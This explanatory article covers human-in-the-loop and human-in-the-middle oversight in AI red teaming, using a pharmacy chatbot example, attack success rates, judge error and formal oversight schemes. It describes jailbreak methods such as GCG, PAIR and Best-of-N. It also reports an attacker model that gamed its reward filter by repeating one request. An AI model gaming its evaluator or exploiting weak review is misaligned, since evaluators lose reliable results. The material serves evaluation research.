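# Human-in-the-loop and human-in-the-middle oversight in AI red teaming and model evaluation

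## The two terms and the testing pipeline they describe

In a mostly automated safety test of an AI model, a human-in-the-loop is a person who must give a verdict or approval before a result counts. A human-in-the-middle works between the automated stages, and their judgement changes what the next stage does.

Both terms come up in red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an adversary would. The name comes from American military simulations during the Cold War, in which the enemy team was red and the home team blue. Security professionals borrowed it for staged break-ins to buildings and computer networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In security, a red team imitates a real attack on a network. Much AI red teaming instead consists of typing messages to a chatbot until it produces something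 its developer tried to prevent, which some experts think is closer to stress-testing software. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines the practice broadly, as a structured exploration of a new system's risks by people or by AI, so under its definition a red team need not include any people.

### A pharmacy chatbot on test

A pharmacy company might want to put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines and, for customers who log in, about their own prescriptions. Before launch, the company would build a testing pipeline, a series of steps from choosing what to test to reporting a result. Software would do some of the steps and people would do the rest.

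The work starts with a threat model, which states who might attack, what they can control and what counts as success. One entry might describe a stranger with no technical skill who can only type into the chat window, and who succeeds if the chatbot reveals another customer's prescription. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests pairing each area of testing with a few plain questions about what the risk is, whom it threatens and who or what poses it. For high-risk systems that act through software tools, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends also recording whether the attacker is an insider, which tools the attacker can reach, and how much deception of staff or users the rules allow. The people who write the first threat model are designing the test and hold neither of the two roles, because no automated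 stage has run yet. But a pharmacist who reads the first round of results and adds a missing attacker, such as a relative asking on a patient's behalf, is a human-in-the-middle, because the addition changes what the next round tests.

An automated attacker, a model or program that writes test inputs meant to make the target fail, is now set to produce ten thousand messages. Before the full run, someone reads a few dozen and notices that nearly all ask about sleeping pills in the same polite tone. That person rewrites the attacker's instructions and gets a more varied batch. This is a clear example of human-in-the-middle work. A pharmacist who writes attacks by hand is instead doing the attacker's job.

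Software then sends each message to the target model, the system under test, and stores the reply. The main human choice at this stage is which version to test, and it is made before the run. As Ahmad and colleagues point out, an early version without safeguards gives a first idea of what the model can do, though generally not the full extent of it, and does not represent the safety of the product that customers will use. During the run, an engineer may watch a dashboard, ready to stop the run if needed. This makes the engineer a human-on-the-loop, a person who watches a process that runs without them and can step in. An engineer who reads the early replies and moves the remaining tests to a different version is making a human-in-the-middle decision.

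An automated judge, which is a model or classifier, then decides whether each reply counts as a failure. Its rule might be to flag any reply that states a dose above the maximum on the leaflet. A pharmacist who confirms or overturns each flag before it enters the count is a human-in-the-loop. The same pharmacist might notice that the judge flags every reply containing the word "overdose", including replies that correctly tell the customer to call an ambulance. The pharmacist acts as a human-in-the-middle by rewriting the rule and having the judge score all ten thousand replies again.

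A person or program has to sort the findings, which means merging duplicates, ranking the results by severity and comparing them with company policy. The policy may have no rule for some findings, such as the chatbot telling a customer to switch to a cheaper brand. Ahmad and colleagues describe such gaps as a regular problem after a red-teaming campaign, and the team then has to write a new policy or revise the behaviour it wants. A manager who decides whether the brand advice counts as a failure is in the loop, while a manager who sends the example back to the attacker and asks for five hundred variations is in the middle.

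In the last two steps, the safety lead signs the report and the chief pharmacist decides whether the chatbot goes live. Both are human-in-the-loop approvals. How much influence the approvers have depends heavily on what they may do besides saying yes or no. A chief pharmacist who can only accept or refuse has no influence on which attacks the company tried. If the pharmacist can also return the report with a note to test Spanish as well, doing so reopens an earlier stage and adds the human-in-the-middle role.

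### What the numbers count

The main figure in such a report is usually the attack success rate. It is commonly measured as either the share of attempts in which the judge finds a failure or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. If the ten thousand messages cover one thousand scenarios with ten attempts each, and the judge flags 250 replies spread over 200 scenarios, the attack success rate is 2.5% per attempt and 20% per scenario.

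Real experiments show gaps of this kind. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained several attacker models at OpenAI to draw unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo, with ten attacks in a row for each goal. One attacker succeeded in 86% of attempts on average, and in 100% when the researchers counted only the best attack in each series of ten.

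The choice of judge can matter even more. The simplest attacker in the same experiment was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. Its reward came from a general-purpose content filter, with a penalty for long messages. It succeeded in 96% of attempts according to that filter, but in none according to a second judge that checked whether the reply met the specific goal set for that attack. In the sample attacks, when the goal was to get the target to justify running someone over with a car, the attacker asked how to stage a fake ransomware attack for a crime film. It asked exactly the same question when the goal was to stir up conflict between people. It had learned to repeat one request that set off the filter. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the 96% would think the attacker had found many ways to break the model. *Effective Automation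 to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no standard definition of how to measure success.

An automated judge can also simply be wrong, and it can be wrong in two directions. Precision is the share of the replies it flags that really are failures. Recall is the share of the real failures that it flags. Suppose that 200 of the pharmacy chatbot's ten thousand replies are truly dangerous, and that the judge's 250 flags break down like this:

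| | Real failure | Acceptable reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,700 | 9,750 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is 150 out of 250, or 60%, and recall is 150 out of 200, or 75%. The true failure rate is 2%, but the pipeline reports 2.5%. The reported rate equals the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so a judge with low precision and low recall can still produce a rate that looks about right.

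With a human-in-the-loop, pharmacists check all 250 flagged replies. If they make no mistakes, they throw out the 100 false alarms, precision rises to 100%, recall stays at 75%, and the reported rate drops to 1.5%. Every failure in the report is now real, but the report understates the failure rate, which it overstated before the review. The 50 dangerous replies that the judge missed are among the 9,750 that nobody read, about one in every 195. To find them, the pharmacists would have to read a sample of the replies that the judge passed, or someone would have to repair the judge. Repairing the judge is human-in-the-middle work, and it is risky because a badly rewritten rule can lower recall instead of raising it.

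Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker trained on the judge's scores can earn credit by exploiting a weakness in the judge instead of one in the target, and they call the problem open. A precision figure measured on ordinary conversations may therefore not carry over to replies that a trained attacker has provoked, since the training favours whatever the judge gets wrong.

### From hand-written attacks to mixed methods

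People originally did most of this by hand. In one well-known effort, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, paid online workers tried to provoke bad replies from chatbots, producing about 5,000 dialogues and 79,000 utterances. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the general set-up, in which workers use an interface that shows them the model's output and build examples that expose its failures. Human testers are expensive, so they produce a limited number and variety of attacks, and they overlook things. Microsoft had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse but still had to withdraw it in 2016, after users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

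*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a pipeline, built at the AI company DeepMind, that automated both the attacks and the judging. A language model called Gopher wrote questions, a chatbot built on the same model answered them, and a smaller classifier decided whether each answer was offensive. In the simplest version, the researchers gave Gopher only the opening of a list, headed as questions to ask someone, and Gopher continued it. This produced half a million different questions, none written by a person. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

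They then tried to make the attacker more effective. Showing it examples of earlier successes helped, as did training it further on them, but reinforcement learning helped most. In its strongest setting, the attacker drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, largely with one trick. In that setting, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Much of the difference between the 3.7% and 40% attack success rates therefore comes from repeating one discovery thousands of times, so the higher rate doesn't mean the chatbot is far worse.

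People still contributed more than the word "automated" suggests, and both roles were already present in 2022, though without these labels. The classifier was trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, so it relied on the work of the paid testers who helped produce that data. Perez and colleagues also mention that finding a good prompt for a new kind of test usually took a few minutes of looking at samples and adjusting the wording, which is the human-in-the-middle role. They advise that when a classifier raises many false alarms, its flags should serve only as candidates for other classifiers or human annotators to validate. When people do this validation and the count isn't final until they finish, they are humans-in-the-loop.

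Perez and colleagues considered missed failures worse than false alarms, so they suggested lowering the score at which a reply is classified as harmful. This catches more real failures but also gives reviewers more false alarms. They also cautioned that a clean result would indicate low risk only on the kinds of questions tested. The 18,444 failures are replies that the classifier labeled harmful, and an error rate of even a few percent among half a million replies could change that number a great deal.

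They presented the method as a complement to human testers and had some evidence that the two find different things. Of the human adversaries' opening questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% for the simplest automated attacker and at most 19% for the ones trained by reinforcement learning.

Mixed methods followed from this. Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) lays out one sequence in which subject experts describe a threat, probe the model informally and standardise the attacks that work, and then a language model writes hundreds or thousands of variations. Ahmad and colleagues list "mixed" as a category beside manual and automated testing, with a similar example in which people write the first set of prompts and a model generates more from them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* still recommends dividing the work this way, with automated attacks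 for breadth and human adversaries for depth.

### Where "human-in-the-middle" comes from

None of these works uses the phrase "human-in-the-middle" for the people involved. The phrase seems to have entered the discussion of red teaming through two articles on the technology news site VentureBeat. The first, on Anthropic, appeared in June 2024, about a week after the company's June 12 post. It credits Anthropic with a human-in-the-middle approach and adds that human insight gives context to the quantitative results of other techniques. The second, from 2025, covers two papers that OpenAI released on November 21, 2024, one by Ahmad and colleagues and the other by Beutel and colleagues. It praises the papers for how well they define the use of "human-in-the-middle design".

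Neither article defines "human-in-the-middle", and the laboratories do not use the term in Anthropic's post, either OpenAI paper or the blog post in which OpenAI announced the papers. VentureBeat presents four steps for using a human-in-the-middle design, but in the paper by Ahmad and colleagues these are the steps of any external red-teaming campaign: choosing the testers, choosing the model version, providing interfaces and instructions, and turning the findings into evaluations. The term fits the paper by Beutel and colleagues even less well, because in their system models generate the goals, write the attacks and grade the results, with no person between those stages. That paper uses "human-in-the-loop" once, about earlier projects in which people helped to collect training data.

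The 2025 article also includes quotations that do not appear in the papers it credits. One, attributed to Ahmad and colleagues, says that automated red teaming becomes significantly more resilient as a defence when "targeted human insight" complements it. This would be useful evidence from a leading developer that human involvement improves testing, but the closest passage in the paper makes a much more modest point about cost, that better automated methods could free human testers to concentrate on the most valuable areas. A second quotation credited to the same paper, on outside specialists and hidden attack paths, is also missing, as is a sentence on reinforcement learning that VentureBeat credits to Beutel and colleagues. The article also describes GPT-4T as a variant built to produce adversarial scenarios, but it was the ordinary GPT-4 Turbo, which served as the target and helped to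 brainstorm goals. These errors don't make the phrase useless, but it carries no technical authority from OpenAI or Anthropic.

"Human-in-the-middle" is also easy to confuse with an unrelated term from computer security, the man-in-the-middle attack. The glossary entry *man-in-the-middle attack (MitM)* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes an attacker who sits between two communicating parties to intercept or alter the data passing between them. NIST is phasing the name out in favour of "machine-in-the-middle" or "on-path" attack. Both the human-in-the-middle and the attacker sit between two points and can change what arrives at the second, but the owner of a testing pipeline puts the human there on purpose, while the attacker is there against the wishes of both parties.

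### Working definitions

"Human-in-the-loop", by contrast, has too many meanings. The European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, use it to mean that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of a system. For the pharmacy, a person would have to be able to intervene in each of ten thousand replies. According to the guidelines, such control is often neither possible nor desirable. Other writers use the term for people who supply training data, or for any arrangement that keeps human expertise in the work. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, by Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, argues that many systems are wrongly called human-in-the-loop, because the person is in control and the AI only assists.

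The narrow sense of human-in-the-loop is more useful for judging a safety evaluation. In this sense, a result counts only with a person's verdict or approval. In the matching sense of human-in-the-middle, a person works between automated stages and changes what the next stage does by altering its instructions, inputs or rules.

The line between the two terms is less clean than their wording suggests, and it holds only if filtering and redirecting are different acts. A reviewer filters by striking out a false alarm and redirects by using that false alarm to correct the judge. Without this distinction, every human-in-the-loop before the final sign-off would also be a human-in-the-middle, because every veto changes what the next stage does. A finding that the pharmacist rejects, for example, never reaches the sorting step. One person can both filter and redirect within a minute, and in a small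 team probably will, so the terms describe what somebody does at a given point in the pipeline and not a job title.

A practical way to tell the roles apart is to ask what happens when the person is absent. Without the human-in-the-loop, results pile up and none of them counts until someone returns. Without the human-on-the-loop, the run continues unmonitored. (The EU guidelines again define this category more broadly, including people who take part in designing the system.) Without the human-in-the-middle, the next stage may wait, but in many pipelines it will run on its old instructions. The attacker keeps sending prompts about sleeping pills, the judge keeps flagging ambulance advice, and the pipeline still produces a complete report with an attack success rate. This absence is the hardest of the three to notice afterwards, unless the report records who changed what between the stages.

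## Formal accounts of what a human reviewer can change

A reviewer can be necessary to a test without being able to correct anything in it. Two papers offer formal ways to distinguish these two roles. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies a set-up by how far a person's answers can alter the output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies it by whether it can produce any output without the person. The two schemes often agree, but they give opposite results for a required sign-off.

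Both papers concern systems in operation, such as a credit-scoring service or a self-driving car. Chiodo and colleagues exclude human input during training and development, and Baum and Laux exclude most design choices and audits after the fact. Neither paper deals with testing pipelines, so applying the schemes to the pharmacy's reviewers extends them beyond their original scope. It means treating the test run as the system in operation and the test report as its output.

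European law has a similar limit. Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems "during the period in which they are in use". Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. A pharmacist who only reviews test results before launch does not meet that requirement. The requirement isn't yet in force. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III apply from December 2, 2027.

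### A program that consults a person

Computability theory studies which problems a program can solve in principle. One of its standard devices is the oracle machine, an ordinary program that can also, at certain points, write a question on a special tape. An answer instantly replaces the question, and the program continues. The theory does not specify where the answer comes from.

Chiodo and colleagues put a person in the oracle's place. The developer writes the program, including the points at which it consults the person, and the person supplies the answers. The answers don't have to be correct or consistent over time, but the developer can't predict them, or they would already be written into the program. The person may also reply with an emergency stop, which halts the program with no output.

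Many questions put to a person have no effect on a program's output, either because the answer is never used or because each answer leads by a different path to the same output. A query is "real" only if the computation branches at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. For example, if the pharmacy's software has a pharmacist rate the politeness of each reply, those queries are real if the ratings determine which replies enter the failure count, but not if the ratings are never used. The option to stop the program does not count as a branch.

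This gives three set-ups:

- In **trivial monitoring**, no query is real. The person can let the program finish or stop it, and nothing else. The program computes what mathematicians call a total function, meaning that each input has one definite output, whoever is watching.
- In **endpoint action**, the program does its work, makes one real query and gives the answer as its output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program turns a problem into a single question for the oracle and passes on the answer unchanged.
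- In **involved interaction**, the program makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit set in advance, and computes further with the answers. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which a program may consult the oracle repeatedly and let each answer shape the next question.

A route planner, for example, can show the driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. It can also start from "I want to visit my sibling", go through a series of questions about dates and luggage, and then recommend the train.

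Counting real queries is hard because whether a query is real depends on the rest of the computation. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a program that tries to guess an integer *n*, the sum of two unknown integers *m* and *k*. Learning whether *m* is even rules out no values of *n*. Learning next whether *k* is even settles whether *n* is even. By the definition, only the second query is real, but it wouldn't be real without the first. Something similar can happen in a test. If the judge passes every Spanish reply, telling the attacker to write in Spanish adds no failures to the report, but it could add many once somebody repairs the judge.

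A fixed list of questions is also weaker than it appears, because in theory a program can replace it with one big question at the end. Twenty yes-or-no questions become a single choice among 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, options. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a person can manage the twenty questions but not the million options. In testing, each option would also be a whole test campaign. If a reviewer chooses between two instructions after each of twenty rounds, the pipeline runs only one campaign, but it would have to run all of them to offer a final reviewer the same choice.

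### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux classify human oversight by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop, acting as a gate, if no output can occur without their contribution. A person is on the loop, acting as a switch, if the process produces an output by default but they can prevent, change or override it, or change the process itself. For example, a safety lead is a gate if a test report needs their approval before it goes out, and a switch if the report goes to the board on Friday unless they object. Baum and Laux argue that these roles differ in kind, although an older scale of automation treats the two arrangements as adjacent steps, levels 5 and 6.

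They divide on-the-loop roles into three modes. In the synchronous mode, the person can step in before a particular output takes effect, as an engineer watching a dashboard might. In the asynchronous mode, the person reviews past activity, for example in a weekly audit, and can change only what the system does later. In the anticipatory mode, the person sets limits before the system runs, such as which software tools an automated attacker may use, and revises them as results come in, because limits that nobody can revisit are just part of ordinary design.

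Reviewing a batch of outputs a day late is still synchronous, "with latency", if none of them has taken effect, so elapsed time does not separate the first two modes. Baum and Laux illustrate this with decisions released only after a batch review. The example is awkward because a release that requires a review looks like a gate under their own definition. The example works better if the batch is released on schedule whether or not the reviewer has finished.

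A human's role also depends on where the process begins and ends. In the example of a self-driving car, the driver is in the loop for lane changes, which need confirmation, and on the loop for the choice of route, which the driver can override. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand has an anticipatory role.

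### Four reviewers at the pharmacy

The table applies both schemes to four people who might review the pharmacy's test.

| Reviewer | Chiodo and colleagues | Baum and Laux |
|---|---|---|
| Can only block release of the report | Trivial monitoring | In the loop if release needs approval; on the loop if the report goes out unless the reviewer objects |
| Relabels the final verdicts | Endpoint action | In the loop if no verdict counts without the reviewer; otherwise on the loop, synchronous |
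| Redirects the attacker after each round | Involved interaction | In the loop if the next round waits; otherwise on the loop, synchronous |
| Reads the logs once a week | No part in a run that has already finished | On the loop, asynchronous, if the reader can change later runs |

The relabeller's row treats the 250 flag checks as one large query, because the list of flags is fixed before the checking starts and no answer changes what comes next. Strictly, if software then calculates an attack success rate from the labels, some computation follows the answer, so the set-up is slightly stronger than endpoint action. The log reader's classification depends on the period considered. Someone who reads the log after this week's run can't affect that run. Over a year of weekly runs, though, the same person's changes are a series of real queries, so the year as a whole is an involved interaction.

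The two schemes classify the first reviewer differently. Baum and Laux say explicitly that a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop, however routine it is. Chiodo and colleagues class a person who can only approve or stop as a trivial monitor, which they equate with being on the loop. The chief pharmacist who must sign the report is therefore in the loop under the first scheme and on the loop under the second. The report doesn't count without the pharmacist's signature, which supports the first classification, but the pharmacist can't change any of the text, which supports the second. The working definition of human-in-the-loop follows Baum and Laux, so it doesn't guarantee that the person can correct anything.

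"Trivial" is a harsh word for a veto, and whether it applies depends on how the output is defined. If the output is the report, refusing to sign leaves no output, and the scheme treats the refusal as changing nothing. If the output is the launch decision, "launch" and "don't launch" are different outputs, and the same refusal counts as a real query. Customers are affected by the launch decision, not the report. Chiodo and colleagues themselves call the power to stop a crucial safety role. A veto can also do harm over many runs if a manager approves only the reports that make the product look safe.

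A human-in-the-middle can be in either of Baum and Laux's categories, in the loop or on the loop, depending on whether the attacker waits for their input. Suppose a pharmacist rewrites the attacker's instructions every evening. The pharmacist does the same work either way, but is in the loop if the attacker waits for the new instructions and on the loop if it starts at nine each morning with whatever instructions it has.

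### What a final reviewer cannot recover

Suppose the pharmacy's threat model lists 12 types of failure, from stating a dangerous dose to revealing another customer's prescription. The attacker aims all 10,000 messages at 3 of them. A final reviewer then labels every reply correctly, so precision and recall on those replies are both 100%. The report still contains nothing about the other 9 types, because the reviewer has no replies about them to relabel. The reviewer can add a warning about the gap or refuse to sign, but neither would show whether the chatbot fails in those 9 ways.

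If the attacker instead works in four rounds of 2,500 messages, and a pharmacist moves it to three new types after each round, it tests all 12 types with about 833 messages each. In the first version, it tested 3 types with about 3,333 messages each and never tested the other 9.

The wider search is more likely to miss a rare failure in the original three types because it sends fewer messages of each. If the chatbot fails on average once in every 1,000 messages of a given type, and the messages are independent, then 3,333 messages have a 96% chance of finding at least one failure, while 833 have a 57% chance. If all 12 types had a failure that rare, the narrow test would find failures in about 2.9 types on average and the wide test in about 6.8. But if the only dangerous failures were in the original three types, the pharmacist would have made the test worse by moving on to other types.

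This job may also not need a person, since a few lines of code could spread 10,000 messages evenly over a list of 12 types. The pharmacist is useful between the rounds for noticing what the code can't, such as that the replies about children's doses are oddly vague and need another thousand messages, or that the list is missing a type. Chiodo and colleagues concede that a query can be real by their definition and still pointless, like having a person work out 1 + 1.

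Even when a test covers every type, a reviewer may see only part of the results, as with the 50 dangerous replies that the pharmacy's judge never flagged. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, argues that oversight of systems in operation also depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, and that appointing competent people is not enough. Its experiment on routing outputs to review covered one task and one model and didn't test reviewers' decisions, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how much damage the problem does.

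### Whether more involvement brings more reliability

Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction, in which a program may consult a person many times, has the greatest potential to make a system reliable. A developer has a given person to consult and chooses the program, whereas computability theorists usually fix a problem and look for oracles that would help solve it. Such programs can solve every problem that programs limited to one question can, and others as well. The researchers also argue that frequent queries give the person more influence over the result, more chances to bring in human values and catch mistakes early, and a better view of what the program is doing.

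The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish reliability. It shows that more outputs become reachable, including bad ones. The pharmacist who can send the attacker to nine untested types can also send it back for another thousand questions about sleeping pills. The result depends on the quality of the pharmacist's answers, and the scheme deliberately includes no assumptions about that quality. The paper has no experiment comparing the three set-ups.

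Involving a reviewer more often can help or harm a test. Suppose a pharmacist makes ten decisions between rounds, each with a 95% chance of being right, and one wrong decision ruins the test. All ten will be right only about 60% of the time, so a single decision would be safer. Suppose instead that the pharmacist has five chances to notice that the judge is using a broken rule, with a 30% chance each time, and noticing once is enough to repair it. The chance of catching the problem rises from 30% with one opportunity to 83% with five. Both calculations treat the decisions as independent, which overstates the benefit in the second case, because someone who has misunderstood the rule will probably miss the problem all five times. More involvement is therefore more likely to help where later rounds can undo an earlier mistake.

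There are good reasons to doubt that reviewers keep answering well as they are asked more questions. Reviewers often accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Drawing on earlier research, *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that approval requests that come too often or under time pressure can lower the quality of review. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls it misleading to assume that combining people with machines is inherently better.

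A court case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA shows how a human reviewer can stop exercising a real choice. SCHUFA calculated scores that banks used to decide who got a loan. Formally, the bank performed an endpoint action, since it could weigh the score and reach its own decision. But banks relied on the scores so heavily that in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated the scoring itself as an automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues describe this as slipping back to trivial monitoring. A bank that accepts everyone above a threshold and rejects everyone below it is applying a rule that a program could apply.

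They suggest that an involved interaction would have prevented this, because a question without a yes-or-no answer is harder to answer without thinking. That may help, but it doesn't guarantee careful review. If the software proposes the next instruction and the pharmacist always clicks "accept", ten rounds of involvement achieve no more than one. The formal label describes what a person could change, which is little evidence of what they do change. Baum and Laux address this by reserving the term "human oversight" for people who are prepared and able to step in and substantially reduce the risk. Under their definition, a person who clicks "approve" without thinking is in the loop but is not an overseer.

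Chiodo and colleagues sort the ways such set-ups fail into five groups:

- **The machine**, for example through biased or invented outputs.
- **The process**, when the person has too little time or power.
- **The interface**, when it gives the person incomplete or confusing information.
- **The person**, through fatigue, automation bias or lack of courage.
- **Outside circumstances**, such as bad laws or political pressure.

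The researchers based the groups on ethics consultations with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, which they then compared with the literature. The groups work as a checklist but don't show how often each failure occurs.

Trivial monitoring is especially vulnerable to human failings, because a passive watcher gets bored or doesn't dare to press stop. Endpoint action depends on a single human action at the end, so a poor interface can make the oversight fail. When Notre-Dame caught fire in 2019, the alarm system sent the word "fire" without the exact location. The employee on duty was three days into the job, the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and the call to the fire brigade came more than 30 minutes after the first detection. In AI testing, a sign-off screen that shows an attack success rate but no sample replies similarly leaves out information the reviewer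 needs.

In April 2025 two men carried guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground even though an AI scanner had flagged both of them, because staff didn't follow up with a metal-detecting wand. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that a long run of false alarms may have tired the staff and made them trust the scanner less. Involved interaction brings more fatigue, more confusion over who does what, and a risk that people will mistake many small exchanges for real control.

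In other cases, the reviewers are capable but have no power. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group couldn't change how the algorithm was applied.

Some of these failures are measurable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes planting known faults and counting how many the reviewer catches. It also proposes comparing how often the reviewer overrules the machine with how often the machine is wrong. The pharmacy's judge raised 100 false alarms among 250 flags, so a pharmacist who upholds all 250 is not really reviewing them. The paper also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This matters because, as Baum and Laux point out, a person who works with a system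 for long enough can start to see cases the way the system does. Such an overseer may share the system's blind spots.

### Explaining a result and answering for it

More human involvement also makes it harder to say who is responsible for the outcome, even as it makes the computation easier to follow. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. They argue that every real query leaves a readable question and answer, which shortens the stretches of opaque computing in between. But each answer changes what the program does next, and each new question changes how the person sees the case, so even a full log may not show which decision led to a bad result. When the person makes a single decision at the end, their contribution is easy to see, but it is hard to see how the machine reached its output.

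At the pharmacy, one pharmacist might limit the attacker to English in round two, and a colleague might relax the judge's rule in round three. If the chatbot later gives a Spanish-speaking customer a dangerous dose, both decisions will be in the log, but they may have mattered only in combination. People tend to blame whoever was closest to the final step. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the system first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, yet the driver was held criminally and civilly liable and the company was not. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could instead draw on British asbestos cases, in which several employers shared liability because each had materially increased the risk.

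Unlike a crash investigator, a testing team can run the test again. If it has kept the model version and every instruction, it can change one instruction, repeat the run several times and measure how much the result changes. This eases the trade-off for decisions early in the pipeline, but the rerun is not a clean experiment, because the pharmacist chose the round-three instructions after reading the round-two results. If the round-two results change, the team must either reuse instructions written for the first run's replies or have the pharmacist choose again, already knowing how the first run ended.

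## Human labels compared with automated judges

Rerunning a test reveals little if the automated judge makes the same mistakes every time. To find those mistakes, people have to label some of the responses and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. Published research often skips this step. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found human annotation in only 13.

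Two studies from 2026 compared automated judges with human labelers, and both tested the same widely used classifier. It did about as well as chance in the first study but was right 90% of the time in the second. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the responses for people to label.

### Two studies of the same judge

The larger study, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, took 100 requests from HarmBench, a public test set of harmful requests, and sent them to four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families using five attack methods. The simplest method sends the plain request several times. GCG adds a string of characters, found by automated search, that makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A variant of GCG also uses a judge's scores to guide the search. In PAIR, a second model repeatedly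 rewrites the request. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 versions with randomly altered characters and keeps the reply that a judge rates as most harmful.

People labelled 6,642 of the replies on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or higher counted as harmful. They rated whether the model went along with the request, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The research team labelled 2,370 replies and paid workers labelled the other 4,272. The team checked 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful.

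The researchers then tested four judges on 2,746 of these replies, chosen so that half were harmful for every pairing of model and attack and guessing would give 50% accuracy. The judges averaged 53% or 57%; the paper gives both figures in different places. The HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of one Llama model's replies to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Changing the score threshold for calling a reply harmful didn't solve the problem. On the Llama model's replies, one judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful reply above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges didn't help much either, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label.

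For all of these figures, people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. Schwinn and colleagues filtered the replies this way because most attacks end in a refusal, and paying people to confirm thousands of refusals would be expensive. Because of this filter, the accuracy figures don't describe all the models' outputs, and the study can't show which failures StrongREJECT missed.

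The filter doesn't weaken one finding about StrongREJECT itself. People found 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five of the flags they checked were false alarms. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% for the harmful replies and 22% for the harmless ones.

False alarms on this scale can change which attack looks best. Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In their main example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N gives the judge many chances to be wrong, and a single flag usually counts as a success. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies.

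Multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision is a rough correction when the rate counts requests rather than single attempts, because it assumes each successful request has only one flagged reply. At a precision of 22%, five independent flags on the same request would include at least one real failure 71% of the time. This supports the researchers' advice to collect several flagged replies per request before counting it as a success. However, the flags are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that wrongly flags one reply to a request will probably wrongly flag other replies to it.

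The second study, *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), used 596 responses from the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate their classifier. This set was not limited to responses that a judge had flagged. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority label. About 270 of the 596 were harmful, a number calculated from the published figures. The last column of the table, calculated from the same figures, shows the attack success rate that each judge's labels would have given.

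| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |

The classifier caught 97% of the real failures but raised quite a few false alarms. The other three judges are general chat models that Gao instructed to grade the responses. Their flags were usually right, but they missed between a third and nearly all of the failures. The reported failure rate for the same responses could therefore be 3% or 53%, depending on the judge.

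Correcting for precision works well for the classifier, lowering its figure from 53% to 44%. It does almost nothing for Qwen2.5-7B, whose figure stays at about 8%, because that model mainly errs by missing failures. Gao tested small models and didn't tune their instructions, so better wording might have raised their recall. The results are weak evidence of how a leading model would perform as a judge.

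### How the choice of responses changes the score

Suppose a test produces 10,000 responses, of which 500 are real failures. An automated judge with a recall of 0.80 flags 400 of the failures. If its false alarm rate is 2%, it also wrongly flags 190 of the 9,500 harmless responses, for a total of 590 flags. It classifies 97% of all responses correctly.

Suppose researchers have people label only those 590 flagged responses, then pick 190 real failures and 190 false alarms to make a balanced set. A second judge that works exactly like the first will flag all 380 and score 50%, even though it would score 97% on the full test.

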